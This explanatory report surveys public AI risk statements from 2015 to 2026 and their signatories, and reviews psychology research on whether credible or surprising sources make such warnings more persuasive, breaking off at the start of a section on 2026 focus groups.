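# Who signs AI risk statements, and how the names affect their reception

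## Public statements on AI risk and the people who signed them

A public statement on AI risk is a short text about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence that an organiser publishes with a list of the people who signed it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an early one in January 2015, a letter supporting research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Such letters were occasional until March 2023, when FLI called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI models. Since then, scientists, company leaders, economists, politicians, actors and YouTube presenters have signed one statement after another, including two in July 2026 alone.

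Public statements on AI risk usually contain very little argument and rely mostly on the signatories' names to persuade. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement in May 2023. It describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no supporting argument. A reader who doubted the risk learns who believes in it but gets no other new reason to do so.

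In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A computer scientist who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would think her a crank. If she sees several hundred of them sign, and knows they have seen each other's names too, she has much less reason to stay silent. On this account, a list of signatories is meant first for other people who might have signed it. The Future of Life Institute also used the phrase "common knowledge" when it introduced its *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, as did John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in the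 comment he attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies.

Organisers also tell outsiders why the names should count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that the statement's signers included people who wrote standard AI textbooks and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The employees behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* instead emphasised their inside access. They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems, and that staff are among the few people able to hold the companies to account. The number of signers matters more than their credentials in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that popular online video makers are promoting to their viewers. Its organisers ask each signer for a postal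 code so that they can send the signature to that person's representative.

### Kinds of signer and kinds of list

The *signatory list* means the names under a statement and the titles and affiliations that readers see beside them. Those titles are chosen, and the same person can appear under different ones. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, signed at least four of the statements described here. CAIS presented him in 2023 as a professor in Montreal, while the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presented him as "Most Cited Living Scientist".

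A signatory is *high-profile* if much of the intended audience recognises their name and *low-profile* if not, regardless of expertise. Andrew Barto co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training software by reward), but most newspaper readers have probably never heard of him. Mark Rober, who signed the Team Human pledge, is not an AI researcher but has 83 million YouTube subscribers. People at a machine-learning conference might well recognise Barto's name and not Rober's.

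An *insider signatory* works or has worked at a company that builds advanced AI. Examples include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the six people who anonymously signed the Right to Warn letter as current or former OpenAI staff. Readers cannot always tell that a signatory is an insider. Anton Korinek helped to organise an economists' statement in July 2026, and the press release for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) described him as a University of Virginia professor "currently on leave at Anthropic". Anyone who saw only the first half would take him for an academic with no stake in the industry.

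*Source credibility* is how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges the source of a message to be. An audience can rate a source high on one and low on the other, most obviously when the source is an insider. Few people doubt that the heads of AI companies know about AI, but when several of them signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

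Organisers also differ in whom they admit. They invite or vet the signers of a *curated list*, while anyone may join an *open list*. The organisers of the red lines call accept only people and bodies "of significant standing or achievement", and they review every submission before publishing it. The Future of Life Institute accepts signatures from the general public, then checks for false ones with an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It also verifies some signers by contacting them directly or finding a public declaration. *Pacing the Frontier* falls between the two types, because employees of any rank at frontier AI companies could sign but nobody else could.

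### The main statements since 2015

Open lists keep growing, so a count means little without its date. The Statement on Superintelligence is the extreme case. On the day it was released, CyberScoop reported more than 700 signers in *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. Soon afterwards, a Center for AI Safety newsletter gave a count above 50,000. The statement's own site has shown an undated count of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That count is presumably older than the 134,015 that FLI's main site showed at some point after 24 March 2026. FLI dates the statement to 22 September 2025, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that it was released a month later.

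The 2026 statements gained signers within days. *We Must Act Now* had just over 200 on 13 July and nearly 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* opened on 28 July with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and found 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of the signers signed as employees without giving their names. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Reuters, in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, named two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the statement's backers.

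The table's figures for the older letters come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, whose totals date from February 2024 or later, and from Fortune's launch-day report (2023). The launch figures for the red lines call come from the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a long public list of endorsers but no published total. The Verge traced it to a private meeting of people invited by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI.

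| Date | Statement | Organiser | Demand | Signers (date of count) | Best-known names | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | FLI | Research on securing AI's benefits and avoiding its pitfalls | 11,251 (February 2024 or later) | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell | Future of Life Institute |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 (February 2024 or later) | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Future of Life Institute |
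| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | CAIS | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority; no specific policy | Over 300 (30 May 2023) | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis | Fortune |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Current and former AI company employees | Four company commitments protecting staff who raise concerns about risk | 13, six of them anonymous (4 June 2024) | Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda; endorsed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* |
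| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | International agreement on prohibited AI uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations (22 September 2025); later over 300 and over 90 (undated) | Mary Robinson, Joseph Stiglitz, Maria Ressa, Yuval Noah Harari | Global Call for AI Red Lines; *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
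| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | FLI | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 700 (22 October 2025); 134,015 (after 24 March 2026) | Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon | CyberScoop; Future of Life Institute |
| March 2026 | The Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition convened by Max Tegmark of FLI | 33 principles, among them human control, child protection and company liability | No total published | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
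| 13 July 2026 | We Must Act Now | Four economists, through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Research and policy to prepare the economy for far more powerful AI | Over 200 (13 July 2026); nearly 2,000 (15 July 2026) | Paul Krugman, Daron Acemoglu, Eric Schmidt | Stanford Digital Economy Lab; Axios |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Frontier AI company employees, with two nonprofits | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 (28 July 2026); 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, John Schulman | The Next Web; Willison |
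| Autumn 2026 | Team Human pledge | Team Human, with CAIS delivering the signatures | A global slowdown of AI through international agreements | No total shown (4 October 2026) | Mark Rober, Kurzgesagt | Team Human |

The famous names used to come mostly from computing. In 2023 CAIS recruited climate scientists, arms-control specialists and a congressman, but its press release led with AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. By 2025 organisers were putting former presidents, Nobel laureates in economics and members of the British royal family at the front. Some gaps among the signatories have also closed. CAIS noted in 2023 that no leader of Meta had signed, but three years later the chief scientist of Meta AI was near the top of the *Pacing the Frontier* list.

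### Four things a list of names can affect

Whether a name "helps" a statement depends on what the organisers hoped to achieve. It is worth keeping four outcomes apart.

Journalists rarely reproduce a statement's full list of signatories. Bloomberg chose Prince Harry and Hinton from hundreds of signatories for its headline. In reporting on *We Must Act Now*, The Decoder emphasized the Nobel laureates, while the Financial Express opened with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and recalled that students had booed him two months earlier for talking about AI at a graduation. Readers of different outlets may therefore form quite different ideas of who signed the same statement.

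Belief in the risk means how likely or how serious people think the danger is. Someone can read a lot of coverage without changing these beliefs. Polls taken after a statement are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind, since many people were already worried. In its May 2023 press release, CAIS cited an earlier poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

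A person may accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic and still oppose banning it, perhaps because she expects other countries to ignore the ban. The May 2023 statement proposes no specific measure, whereas the core of the Statement on Superintelligence is a call for such a ban.

Action by officials includes laws, hearings and funding, as well as weaker gestures. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate in order to "pace the frontier", in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The phrase echoes the employees' statement from five weeks earlier. But the lawmakers presented the alarming behaviour of recent AI models as their warning shot, and it is hard to know how much the list of employees influenced the letter.

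A name might do well on one of these and badly on another. A prince can probably get a statement into newspapers that would otherwise ignore it, but their readers may not find the warning any more believable.

### Why the letters are not experiments

An obvious way to study the effect of names is to compare letters with different signers. The AI risk statements of March and May 2023 look like a good pair because they appeared about two months apart and concerned the same technology. The Decoder listed Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers of the first. Bengio and Russell also signed the second, joined by Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even if the second was better received, it would be unclear whether the chief executives made the difference.

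We can't tell from this comparison whether the names affected the reception, because almost everything else changed too. The March signers made a specific and burdensome demand in a letter of several paragraphs. The May signers endorsed a single sentence that proposed no policy, and such a sentence may draw less opposition whoever signs it.

The timing differed too. The May statement coincided with a meeting of the US-EU technology council, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, so officials and reporters had a reason to be thinking about AI that week. Hinton's departure from Google had also made news since the first letter. By May the public had heard two months of argument over that letter, including the complaint, reported by Time, that talk of an apocalyptic future distracts from the harm AI companies do in the present.

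Even with better data on timing, the effect of the names would be hard to separate from the effect of the wording, because people decide whether to sign after reading the text. The head of a company that is training a large model can sign a sentence about global priorities much more easily than a demand that he stop. If the wording of the May statement both attracted the chief executives and made its reception more favorable, their names would be associated with a favorable reception even if no reader cared about them. Statistical analysis can't separate these effects either, because the table has only ten statements, which differ in at least four ways.

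An experiment avoids this problem by holding the text fixed. A researcher shows everyone the same sentence, randomly varies the names beneath it, and asks how likely people think the risk is or whether they would back a given policy. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in the answers has to come from the names. The method works well for measuring belief and policy support. It is much harder to apply to press coverage and official action, because nobody can randomly assign the signers of a real letter to different newspapers or legislatures. For those two outcomes, the record of the letters remains a large part of the evidence, even though it is confounded.

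## Whether a credible source makes a risk claim more believable

Since at least the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that attribute the same text to different sources. The results suggest that a credible source makes a claim more persuasive, but mainly compared with a source people distrust. Swapping one respectable source for another seems to change very little, and two experiments published in 2025 found almost no difference. Famous names may matter more for AI risk statements than they did in these experiments, because the statements give readers little else to judge by.

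### From noticing a name to believing a claim

Suppose a reader sees a statement that AI could cause human extinction, signed by Geoffrey Hinton. His name can only affect what she believes if she notices it. Experimenters usually make the source obvious, but someone who skims a headline about "experts" may never find out who signed. She also needs some opinion of Hinton, and his expertise won't do much to persuade her if she thinks he exaggerates for attention.

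She might accept the claim because Hinton probably knows what he's talking about, or discount it if she distrusts him. Low credibility may also act as a forewarning that puts people on guard against persuasion, according to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a psychology paper on why people keep relying on information after it has been corrected. Or the name might prompt her to examine the claim more carefully, and then her response depends on what she finds.

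People can rate a source as more credible without changing their other beliefs. *Social Media Health Information Formats and Endometriosis Treatment-Seeking Intentions* reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,500 participants, some of whom saw an Instagram post from the World Health Organization while others saw one from an anonymous user. The first group rated their source as more credible, but they were no more likely to think that other people favoured the surgical procedure in question, and no more confident that they could get it themselves. This is only weak evidence about persuasion, because neither result shows whether people believed the post. But it is a good reason not to assume that people will follow the sources they say they trust in polls.

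### An early experiment, and how the effect faded

The best-known test is *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, by the Yale psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951). They surveyed students in a history course about their opinions on various topics. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and asked the students to read four short articles. One was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. It ended with the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, for some students and Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others. In the earlier survey, 94 percent of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1 percent for Pravda.

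The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones, giving 122 readings of each kind. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases where a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those where the student moved away from it. The net shift was 23.0 percent of cases for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84 percent of quiz questions correctly after reading a trusted source and about 82 percent after a distrusted one.

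The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, the net shift in opinion was 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On the future of movie theatres, a gossip columnist whom most of the students distrusted shifted opinion slightly more than Fortune magazine did. Each figure is based on only about 30 readings, so the reversal could easily be chance. Still, the submarine article is the closest of the four to a warning about AI, because it makes a technical claim about what a new technology can do that few readers could check. That's some reason to expect larger source effects on AI than the average suggests, although hardly any signer of an AI letter is as unpopular as Pravda was at Yale in 1951.

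A reader's existing opinion mattered about as much as the source did. Hovland and Weiss asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Students who already agreed with the conclusion said yes 72 percent of the time if they trusted the source and 51 percent if they didn't. Among students who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50 and 37 percent.

Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4. The net shift was now about 12 percent for trusted sources and 14 percent for distrusted ones, so the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Psychologists call the delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss attributed it to people remembering the content of a message for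 longer than they remember to reject it. If asked, a student might still have recalled that the submarine article came from Pravda, but he no longer thought of Pravda when he thought about submarines.

If that's right, reminding people of the source should bring the gap back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953, and Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) report the results in their review of the field, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. Right after the message, the credible source led the non-credible one by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). Three weeks later, the lead had shrunk to 0.02 among people who got no reminder and grown to 0.75 among those who did. With only about 90 people in each condition, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the lead clearly shrank in one group and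 grew in the other.

Hovland and Weiss also pointed out that people may not forget the source if they closely associate the speaker with the position. This probably applies to a handful of signers of AI statements. Anyone who knows Hinton's name is likely to know what he thinks about AI, and each new interview reminds them. When readers see a signer's name only once, in a list, I expect any effect of the name to be mostly gone within a month.

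The same process could in principle help a statement that people initially reject because of who signed it. But Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled the experiments on the sleeper effect and found that persuasion grew over time when the arguments had made a strong impression to begin with, and more so when people were able or motivated to think about the message. A one-sentence statement has no arguments to remember once the reader has forgotten the distrusted name, so organisers probably shouldn't count on people coming to accept it later.

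Hovland and Weiss also had no group of students who read the articles without a source, as they noted themselves. They interpreted their results mainly as an effect of people rejecting the distrusted sources. If so, Oppenheimer's name might have added nothing to an anonymous article, and the whole difference might have come from Pravda's name making the article less believable. An organiser therefore can't learn from this experiment whether adding another Nobel laureate would make a statement more believable.

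### When the source matters more than the argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the *elaboration likelihood model* in the 1980s to explain why the source of a message matters more in some cases than in others. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. According to the model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue form their opinion from the quality of the arguments and anything else they consider relevant. Otherwise, people rely on cues that take little effort to process, such as the speaker's credibility or how many others seem to agree. The model also predicts that opinions formed through careful thought last longer than those based on cues.

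Suppose an article argues that AI models could help terrorists make a virus. A virologist who works on biosecurity will probably check whether the steps it describes are realistic, and won't care much who wrote it. A reader with no background in biology can't do that, so she may go by whether the author is a professor. If the author is a film actor instead, the model predicts that her belief in the claim will fall more than the virologist's.

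The short statements on AI risk don't fit this model well. Its standard prediction is that careful readers pay less attention to the source, but this assumes that the message contains arguments for them to think about. The 22-word extinction statement has none, so a careful reader can evaluate it only by considering what it means that these particular people signed. Expert opinion is relevant evidence on a question like this, so the names might influence both careful and careless readers, for different reasons. I don't think the usual experiments tell us much about this case, because they almost always give people arguments to read.

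Kumkale and colleagues tested the model's main prediction by combining 53 sets of data from longitudinal experiments, with 4,502 participants in total. All of the experiments compared a credible source with a non-credible one and measured opinions at least twice after the message. On average, people who heard from the credible source were more persuaded by 0.35 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.21 at the later measurement, which came about two weeks later on average. The first difference means that the typical person who heard from the credible source was more persuaded than about 64 percent of the people who heard from the other one, compared with 50 percent if the source made no difference.

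The effect depended heavily on whether people already had an opinion:

| Audience | Lead of the credible source right after the message | Lead at the later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

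*Leads in standard deviations, from Kumkale and colleagues.*

The results in the top half of the table fit the elaboration likelihood model, since people with less knowledge relied much more on the source. In the bottom half, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 was small enough to be due to chance. Kumkale and colleagues concluded that limited knowledge makes people rely more on the source only when they have no existing opinion. Petty and his colleagues had argued that existing opinions shouldn't make this difference, so the result counts against part of their position.

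These numbers may be too high for our purposes. Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which participants did not see the credible source as more credible. That makes sense for testing a theory, but it excludes the cases where a well-chosen name did not add credibility. They also inferred whether people had opinions from the topic instead of measuring it. They assumed that people had opinions on abortion and gun control, but not on an advertisement for a fictitious product. The comparison is also, again, with a source chosen for its lack of credibility.

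The top row would have been a reasonable guess for AI risk in 2015, when most members of the public had probably never considered whether AI might cause a catastrophe. By 2023, polls were already finding that a majority of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. People who have held an opinion for several years without knowing much about the technology belong in the third row. A credible source could have more influence on opinions about specific policies. For example, hardly anyone outside the field has a settled view on whether the US government should help build tools for pacing automated AI development, as employees asked it to do in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

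Kumkale and colleagues stopped collecting studies in June 2007, but a more recent meta-analysis, *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, covers 18 experiments with 14,188 participants. Cues about the source of a post, or about how many other users endorsed it, raised the perceived credibility of the information by 0.31 standard deviations. Source cues had a larger effect than endorsements, and the effect was especially strong among students. The 0.31 figure is close to the older average of 0.35, but that average measured changes in opinion. Rating a post as credible is easier than changing one's opinion because of it, so these cues probably had a smaller effect on opinions.

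### Two experiments from 2025

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI itself. They recruited a representative sample of 2,142 Americans online and divided them into five groups, one of which read nothing. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. The other two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of entire countries. Within each pair, the texts gave the same facts and figures, but one cited scientific research and the other a news article.

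The content of the messages affected participants' ratings far more than the source did. Participants rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100, and the group that read nothing gave it an average of 8.5. The positive message raised the average by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative message lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and 30.4 when it came from the news, so the news had, if anything, a slightly larger effect.

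Brodeur and colleagues also asked about regulation, subsidies and household appliances. They found a difference between scientists and the news on only one question, about preferences for an AI-enabled fridge. Researchers who test this many outcomes should expect roughly one such result by chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of heating choices by Hafner and colleagues, which similarly found that the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference, although the framing of the message did.

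Despite this result, people may still care who warns them about AI. The two sources differed very little. Participants never saw the name of a scientist or a journalist, just phrases such as "a recent scientific study" and "a recent news article". A reader could reasonably assume that the news article was reporting on scientific research, as it was. Brodeur and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations between groups, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The texts were also full of figures, such as the claim that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and participants could form an impression from these without a famous name.

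The other experiment is about AI as an author, not as a subject. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, including letting colleges pay student athletes and researching how to cool the climate artificially. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans one argument each. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no information about the author.

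The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who thought they were reading a human expert moved about one point more than those who thought they were reading an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.8 points in favour of the AI label to 2.9 points in favour of the human one. Results for the AI label and no label differed by only 0.1 points, which implies that calling the author a policy expert added only about one point compared with saying nothing.

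Around nine in ten participants believed the authorship they had been told, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring the labels. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the argument or whether they would share it. Older participants were an exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

This seems at first to conflict with the older research. Gallegos and colleagues picked policies on which few people had firm opinions, to give the messages the best chance of working, and Kumkale and colleagues found a lead of 0.75 standard deviations in that situation. I can see three possible explanations. First, none of the labels named a discredited source such as Pravda, since one group's label named an "expert" AI and another's a human expert. Second, the messages offered evidence, so participants could base their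 opinions on more than the source. Third, Gallegos and colleagues had asked the model to use expert endorsement to persuade, so people in all three groups read about experts who backed the policy, whatever the label said.

The last explanation seems particularly relevant to open letters. Newspaper reports on new AI statements often mention that leading scientists have warned about the risk before. Readers who already know this learn little from seeing another scientist's name. The first famous signer of a warning could therefore matter much more than the twentieth, although neither experiment tested this.

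### The Existential Risk Observatory's media tests

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, studied warnings of extinction directly. It ran surveys in December 2022 and April 2023, before most of the statements described earlier appeared. The surveys are mainly of historical interest, as early attempts to measure how coverage of AI risk affects an audience, and campaigners could easily read too much into them.

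In the April round, seven groups of 50 Americans each read one article or watched one video about the danger. Before and afterwards, they listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century. In the group that read The Economist, 52 percent added AI to their list or ranked it higher afterwards, which counted as greater awareness. The figure was 48 percent for items from CNN and CNBC and for a Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, and around 30 percent for two items from Fox News. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in each of The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox groups. The Observatory suggested that reputable outlets raise awareness more effectively.

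That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it. Each group saw a different item, so the outlet, speaker, arguments, length and sometimes format all changed together. The Observatory acknowledged that several of the more successful items featured well-known people or professors. Yudkowsky's essay might have done well because readers trusted Time or because he argued his case forcefully.

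The Observatory tested two Time articles, one by Yudkowsky and one by Barten and Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points. The other article raised it by about 4, among the smallest increases in the round. The Fox News video raised it by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did. If trust in the outlet were the main factor, the two Time articles should have had similar effects and the Fox video should have had the smallest.

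The groups were also very small. With 50 people, a result of 48 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so many of the rankings could change if someone repeated the survey. The survey also had no control group that read about something else. People who have just read an article about AI killing everyone will naturally mention AI when asked the same question again minutes later, which tells us little about what they believe the following week.

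The most durable finding may be that the share of participants who listed AI before reading the articles rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 12.3 percent in April 2023. An audience in which about nine in ten people did not list AI is much closer to the top row of Kumkale and colleagues' table than today's public is, so even a well-designed experiment from that period might overstate the effect of a famous name today.

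### How large an effect to expect

Replacing a distrusted source with a trusted one might at first shift belief by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation among members of the public who already have some opinion about AI. I expect this to fall below a fifth of a standard deviation within a few weeks, unless something reminds people who made the claim. Replacing one respectable source with another, or adding an expert's name to a text that already contains evidence, should have a much smaller effect. The 2025 experiments are compatible with no effect, and in Gallegos and colleagues' case a guess above about three points out of a hundred is hard to justify.

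The main reason to expect a larger effect is that AI risk statements contain so little argument. If readers have only the names to go on, the effect could be closer to what Hovland and Weiss saw for Oppenheimer and Pravda. An experiment could settle this by showing readers the same bare sentence with Hinton's name, with an unknown professor's name, and with no name. A better experiment would also include a version with a paragraph of reasons. I would be surprised if the names mattered as much in that version.

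These experiments also don't measure the effect of the press coverage a famous name can attract, since the researchers paid people to read or had them read in a classroom. If a celebrity brings a warning many more readers, even a tiny effect per reader could add up.

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, a short argument moved opinion by almost ten points, while the expert label added about one. Organisers who mainly want to change what readers believe might therefore achieve more by adding several sentences of reasons than by recruiting several more laureates. However, a longer text could easily attract fewer signatures.

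## Company leaders and employees as signatories

People who earn their living from AI have a reason to call it safe, so when they sign a warning, readers may conclude that the evidence is strong. Experiments in other settings support this reasoning, but it is weaker for the heads of AI companies, because calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. This problem applies less to employees, at least until their employers endorse the statement they signed.

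### Why a surprising speaker persuades

In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had a criminal argue for stronger law enforcement. According to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly, he was very persuasive, because people place more trust in speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied how listeners reach that judgement. Participants read about a small western town with a pollution problem. Its main employer could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the local river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he used to have ties to environmental interests, and others that his ties had been to industry.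 The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The lawyer's speech persuaded people less when they could have predicted what he would say. When he had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called a *knowledge bias*. When he was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, a *reporting bias*, and rated him as insincere.

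In effect, participants were asking why he had taken this position. They learned little about the river from the speech when his background or his audience was enough to explain it. When both gave him reason to take the opposite position, the most plausible remaining explanation was that the river really was in danger.

Two kinds of bias could affect signatories from AI companies. A safety researcher may have joined because she already feared a catastrophe, which would make her sincere but not neutral. A chief executive who testifies to senators may tell them what he thinks they want to hear.

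Wood cites nine earlier studies, the oldest from 1942, that generally found the same pattern. But the effect did not always appear, and few experimenters checked what people expected the speaker to say. In one study, by Koeske and Crano, a predictable speaker lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one about whom people had no expectations. So the penalty for having an obvious interest may be small.

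Wood also suspected that a surprising speaker would stop being persuasive if the claim was too far from what the listener already believed. Someone who finds a claim absurd won't believe that the speaker was convinced by the facts, and may look for a hidden motive instead. A warning about human extinction could easily get this reaction.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

An AI company's warning about its models can also promote them, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A tobacco executive's warning that cigarettes cause cancer would not make people want to smoke more. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for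 safety slowdown* (2026). That figure is a reason to worry that AI may soon build its own successors, but it is also strong advertising for Claude as a coding assistant.

Critics objected as soon as the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement in 2023. Columbia Journalism Review summarised their complaint as being that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to sound both all-powerful and responsible with their power. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signers were essentially saying "hold me back!", which he considered a bluff.

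Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Other critics think big companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. An executive could gain in any of these ways without lying. Rushkoff told Popular Science that the signers, or most of them, meant well.

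Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the signatures differently. He described the statement, which aimed to bring private concerns into the open, as a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He also said it would be reckless to ignore present harms, or to address them and neglect future ones.

Hendrycks compared the signers to the atomic scientists who warned the world about their own invention. Columbia Journalism Review raised a similar comparison with John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. He thought the AI warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously. The comparison shows that people can sincerely fear what they have helped to build. But the physicists weren't running companies that sold the technology they warned about, so their readers had less reason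 to suspect a sales pitch.

A better reply to the charge of marketing is that many signers had no AI company to promote. Hinton had just left Google, and hundreds of others were academics, so a desire to sell AI products can't explain why they signed. A reader who ignores every executive on the list still has most of the evidence. This defends the statement but does little to show that the executives' names made it more convincing.

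Signing was easy for the executives because the statement required nothing of them. Hendrycks told the New York Times that he had avoided a long list of interventions because it would dilute the message. None of this shows that advertising was the executives' motive. In 2026, when critics accused AI companies of using another letter to shut out competitors, The Next Web called the accusation "a charge, not a proven motive".

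A warning from an AI executive is no longer very surprising. Someone in 2023 might have been startled to hear that the head of OpenAI was worried about his own technology, but by 2026 he and his rivals had been saying so for years. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment suggests that a message is more persuasive when it contradicts what people expect the speaker to say. If so, this advantage should have shrunk considerably for AI executives.

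### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some recent evidence on how the public takes executives' warnings. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

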